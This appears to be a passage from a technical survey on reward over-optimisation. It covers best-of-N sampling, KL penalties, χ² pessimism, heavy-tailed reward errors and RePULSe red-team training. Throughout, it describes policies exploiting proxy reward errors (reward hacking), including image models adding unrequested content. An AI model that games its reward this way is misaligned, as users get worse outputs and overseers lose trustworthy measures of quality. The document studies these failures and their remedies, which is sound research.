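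The second model should cover as many kinds of bad answer as possible, so it trains on the forward KL, using a version of contrastive twist learning. A pass-or-fail target, which counts only answers below a reward threshold, did worse in limited tests. It gives no signal when a batch contains no answers below the threshold.

The first test used DistilGPT2, one prompt and answers of at most two tokens, so that the researchers could calculate the total probability of words on a list of mostly swear words. PPO and a simpler policy gradient reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

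Two larger tests used a 135-million-parameter model with answers of up to 20 tokens and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with answers of up to 100. Training used 20,000 prompts, some ordinary and some designed to provoke bad answers. RePULSe needs two sets of samples per step, so for the same number of samples it made half as many updates to the language model as the other methods. It still achieved a better trade-off between the share of bad answers and the average reward after the KL penalty, though for the smaller model this advantage appeared only at low shares of bad answers. An automated attack that searches for harmful additions to a prompt also appeared to succeed less often against models trained with RePULSe, but this test covered only ten prompts.

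An answer counted as bad if its reward fell below a threshold, set so that most answers below it were clearly bad. The same reward model guided the training, so the test can't detect harmful answers that it scores too highly. The researchers also measured the share of bad answers by ordinary sampling, with 50,000 answers per training run for the smaller model and 10,000 for the larger one. A one-in-a-million failure would almost certainly not appear in either set. The second model could in principle serve as a proposal distribution for estimating such probabilities, but the researchers used it only to find training examples.

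The advantage also depends on how long training lasts. The main tests used strong KL penalties, under which the language model had nearly stopped improving. With weaker penalties, RePULSe could still beat other methods that made the same two passes over the prompts, but it fell far behind methods that needed less compute per step and used the savings to make four. RePULSe is also harder to apply to a model that is already safe, because the second model then has few bad answers to learn from. And since the second model learns to produce harmful text, a capable version could do serious damage if someone stole or released it.

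Wu and Hilton propose training the model directly to lower an estimate of its failure probability. When the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train on them. An estimate based on activations could guide training even when nobody can find such an input, but Wu and Hilton have not yet tried this.

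## When the reward is wrong

An error in the weight goes straight into the target. Suppose a scorer returns φ′(x) where the correct weight is φ(x). The target it defines is

σ′(x) = σ(x) · φ′(x)/φ(x) · Z/Z′

where Z′ is the base model's average wrong weight. The factor Z/Z′ is the same for every output, so an exact sampler reproduces every relative error in full.

In the two-token example, suppose AY is a bad output that should have a weight of 1, but the scorer gives it 20. The products p0·φ′ are then 0.54 for AX, 1.20 for AY, 0.20 for BX and 0.80 for BY, which sum to 2.74. AY has probability 0.44 under this target and 0.06 under the base model. Best-of-N returns AY whenever it is among the draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.94^N.

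| Sampler | Bad output AY | Good output BY |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Best-of-8 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Exact sampler for the wrong target | 0.44 | 0.29 |

A weaker search can therefore be safer than an exact sampler. The share of BY peaks at seven draws and then falls, while the average score keeps rising. This is over-optimisation: the score under an imperfect reward improves while the quality it should measure declines. (The power distribution's preference for very short texts is a similar case, in which a better sampler gives worse outputs.)

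### Early measurements

Measuring over-optimisation requires many judgements of true quality, which are expensive to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with its "gold" scores and used them to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and measured the gold score.

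The gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-N: a·d − b·d²

reinforcement learning: a·d − b·d·log d

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form from data with up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. With reinforcement learning, the gold score rose and then fell at far larger KL than with best-of-N, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit another.

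The problem also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by win rates judged by GPT-4 and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also describes methods such as DPO.

### Evidence from newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached with up to 8,192 draws. This peak grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

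They also derive an upper limit on the gain. If true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, no method that learns from M comparisons and stays within a KL divergence K of the base model can gain more than

s·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a KL of about log(pM), optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. More data raises this limit slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 37%. The experiments rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but for the smallest proxy, log M fits about as well as √(log M). As in the earlier study, the gold score measures agreement with a larger model, not with people.

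In image generation, the independent measure is often a second preference model. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), the training reward and PickScore, a preference model held out from training, rose together at first, but PickScore stalled or declined late in training. By then the image model had begun to add people who weren't in the prompt and to drift towards an anime style. *GARDO* (2025) trained with Flow-GRPO on a reward for legible text in images and found that image quality fell as the reward rose. *DiT-Air* (2025) stopped training early because HPSv2 sometimes gave very high scores to poor images. Gains on the score used in training, which many image papers report, are therefore weak evidence of better images.

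Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, argue that true quality changes direction at most once as N grows, so there is a single best N. They claim this for any bounded true reward, but it does not hold for all of them. Suppose a scorer ranks four groups of outputs from lowest to highest as follows.

| Group | Share of base outputs | True quality |
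|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0.5 |
| Good | 9% | 1 |
| Bad | 0.99% | 0 |
| Excellent | 0.01% | 1 |

Under best-of-N, average quality rises from 0.54 at N = 1 to 0.72 at N = 30, falls to 0.06 at N = 500, and then rises to 0.99 at N = 50,000. Average quality is guaranteed to have a single peak as N grows if true quality rises and then falls along the scorer's ranking. HedgeTune, the tuning method Khalaf and colleagues propose, also needs examples with known true rewards.

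### Coverage and the limits of best-of-N

Huang and colleagues ask how good a response any selection method can guarantee when the reward model is imperfect. They measure its error on the base model's outputs:

ε² = E_p0[(r̂(x) − r*(x))²]

Here r̂ is the reward model's score and r* the true reward, both between 0 and R. They compare each method with a reference distribution π that has a high true reward, such as the base model conditional on a correct answer. The method's regret is the amount by which its average true reward falls short of π's. Coverage describes how readily the base model produces what π produces:

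C(π) = E_π[π(x)/p0(x)]

A small C(π) means good coverage. If π is the base model conditioned on a correct answer, C(π) is one divided by the pass rate.

Coverage matters because a reward model can be accurate on typical outputs and badly wrong on rare ones. For any distribution q, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_q[|r̂(x) − r*(x)|] ≤ √(C(q)·ε²)

q can exploit rare errors only by making rare outputs common, which increases C(q). Huang and colleagues prove that when the coverage coefficient is at least 16, no method can guarantee a regret below ¼·√(C(π)·ε²).

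Best-of-N makes no output more than N times as likely, so its own coefficient is at most N and its average error at most √(N·ε²). If N is at least a constant times C(π)·log(R/ε), its regret is at most, up to constant factors,

R·C(π)·log(R/ε)/N + √(N·ε²)

The first term reflects the risk that the batch contains no response good enough to compete with π. It shrinks as N grows, but the second term grows. Suppose the base model writes a certain false answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model gives it the top score of 1 instead of 0. If all other scores are correct, ε is only 0.01. But if this answer outranks all others, best-of-100 returns it 1% of the time and best-of-10,000 returns it 63% of the time.

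With the best compromise on N, the regret shrinks as ε^(2/3), whereas the lower limit for all methods shrinks as ε. At ε = 0.001, ignoring other factors, these are 0.01 and 0.001. Huang and colleagues prove that for every N, there is a problem with good coverage on which best-of-N has a regret of about ε^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, so no single N closes the gap on all such problems.

Best-of-N is nearly optimal under uniform coverage, a stricter condition that limits the largest value of π(x)/p0(x) instead of its average. The largest value and the average are equal when the weights are pass-or-fail, so best-of-N with a well-chosen N is nearly optimal in that case.

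### Pessimism through rejection sampling

Since a large C(q) permits a large error, a cautious method can penalise it directly. This is a form of pessimism, which means judging each option by a low estimate of its true reward. The objective becomes

E_q[r̂(x)] − (β/2)·(C(q) − 1)

where C(q) − 1 is the χ²-divergence from the base model. The following lines compare its optimum with the exponentially weighted target:

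χ² penalty: p0(x)·max(0, (r̂(x) − λ)/β)

KL penalty: p0(x)·exp(r̂(x)/β)/Z

The constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Under the χ² penalty, the weight is zero for rewards below λ and grows linearly above it. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, this weight makes an output at most 11 times as likely as under the base model, while the exponential weight can make it up to 22,000 times as likely.

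With the mistaken reward in the two-token example, the χ² target at β = 1 gives AY probability 0.21 and BY 0.39. An exponential target with the same average score gives them 0.25 and 0.30. The χ² penalty therefore reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. At β = 0.1, its target gives AY probability 0.97.

Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from the χ² target in three steps.

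1. Draw N outputs from the base model and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the average of max(0, (r̂(x) − λ)/β) over these outputs is 1.
3. Draw another N outputs, accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by (R − λ)/β, and return the first one accepted.

If no output passes, the algorithm returns one more draw from the base model. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues reused the first batch in step 3 and fell back on best-of-N.

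When N is at least a constant times (R/β)·log(R/(βε)), the regret is at most, up to constant factors,

√(C(π)·ε²) + β·C(π) + ε²/β

This bound doesn't depend on N, so extra draws can lower quality, but not below a fixed floor. Setting β = ε/√C(π) gives a regret of about √(C(π)·ε²), which matches the limit for all methods, but ε and C(π) are usually unknown. In some cases, no choice of β gives exponential weighting the same guarantee.

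Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm with up to 8,192 draws per question. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy from ordinary Mistral-7B answers, with the reward models in order of size.

| Reward model | GSM8K: best-of-N | GSM8K: pessimism | MATH: best-of-N | MATH: pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1 | +4.2 | −20.1 | +10.3 |
| Gemma-RM | +22.5 | +25.4 | +47.5 | +46.2 |
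| Llama-RM | +58.3 | +57.3 | +133.1 | +129.6 |
| ArmoRM | +63.7 | +53.2 | +102.1 | +91.4 |

With the smallest reward model, best-of-N did worse than no selection, while pessimism did slightly better than no selection. With the largest reward model, best-of-N was better in seven of the eleven combinations of base model and task. For one GSM8K question that Huang and colleagues examined, ArmoRM scored at least one right answer higher than every wrong answer, so a larger N could only help.

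Many of the differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours pessimism, because it uses the best β for each case but a fixed N for best-of-N. With a well-chosen N, the two methods performed similarly, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the tasks being pass-or-fail. Pessimism does let a developer who has set β increase N with less risk, but setting β well still requires a reliable measure of quality.

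*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) builds pessimism into the score instead. It trains a predictor to match the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then lowers the scores of responses where the match is poor, which suggests they are unusual. On GSM8K, accuracy with this method kept rising with N, while accuracy with ordinary best-of-N rose and then fell.

### What the KL penalty guarantees

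A small KL divergence from the base model limits the harm a wrong reward can do. If true quality lies between 0 and 1, its average can't fall by more than √(KL/2), by Pinsker's inequality. This limit is 0.1 at a KL of 0.02, but it reaches 1 at a KL of 2, and from there on it rules nothing out. At a KL of 5, a model can give the same answer every time, even if the base model gives it only once in 148 attempts. The wrong target in the two-token example has a KL of only 0.71 from the base model.

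Gao and colleagues found that the gold score in reinforcement learning depended only on how far the model had moved from the base model, regardless of the penalty on that movement. The penalty acted like stopping training early, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

Whether the penalty can work depends on the distribution of the errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as true quality plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. When the score is heavy-tailed, some models have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

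For example, suppose scores above t have probability 1/t³ under the base model. A model could shift one output in 10,000 to scores above a million and leave the rest unchanged. This raises the average score by about 150 at a KL of only 0.003. If the extreme scores come from errors, true quality hardly changes. The exponentially weighted target doesn't exist here, because Z is infinite. Real reward models have finitely many inputs and thus a maximum score, but that maximum could be high enough to cause the same problem.

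Light-tailed errors are safe if they are independent of true quality. For example, if quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with variances 1 and s², exponential weighting raises average quality by 1/β and average error by s²/β. The score rises by more than quality does, but average quality never declines, however small β is.

The weak point is the assumption that the reward's errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where errors average zero at every level of quality but vary only among mediocre outputs. Selecting for very high scores then returns mediocre outputs whose errors raised their scores. They suspect this kind of dependence explains the declines Gao and colleagues measured.

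Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed. So did one model's scores for random tokens, while the other's were ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring texts, but using the best one they found 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

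### Other remedies

**A larger β** gives some protection against a wrong reward. In the two-token example, raising β from 1 to 2 lowers AY from 0.44 to 0.19 and BY only from 0.29 to 0.28. The larger β has to apply to the final target, so methods such as DAS, which introduce the reward gradually but end at full strength, don't give this protection.

Capping the weights at 4 lowers AY to 0.13 and raises BY to 0.45. A cap also removes heavy tails, but it can't correct errors below the cap, and it hides real differences above it. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a trading program with clipped rewards would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

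**Reward ensembles.** Averaging the log weights of three scorers lowers AY to 0.10 when only one of them makes the mistake. If all three make it, averaging leaves AY unchanged. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation in language models. *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (2025) suggests, based on the language results, that ensembles might also help image models.

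**Soft selection.** As N grows, the probability of AY approaches 0.44 under soft best-of-N, matching the wrong target, and 1 under ordinary best-of-N. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection among 75 candidate actions for robots. Some settings raised the rate of safe task completion about 8 to 9 percentage points above the unsteered model's 43.8%, but very soft selection lost most of that gain. No single setting was best for both safe completion and safety violations under every type of scoring error.
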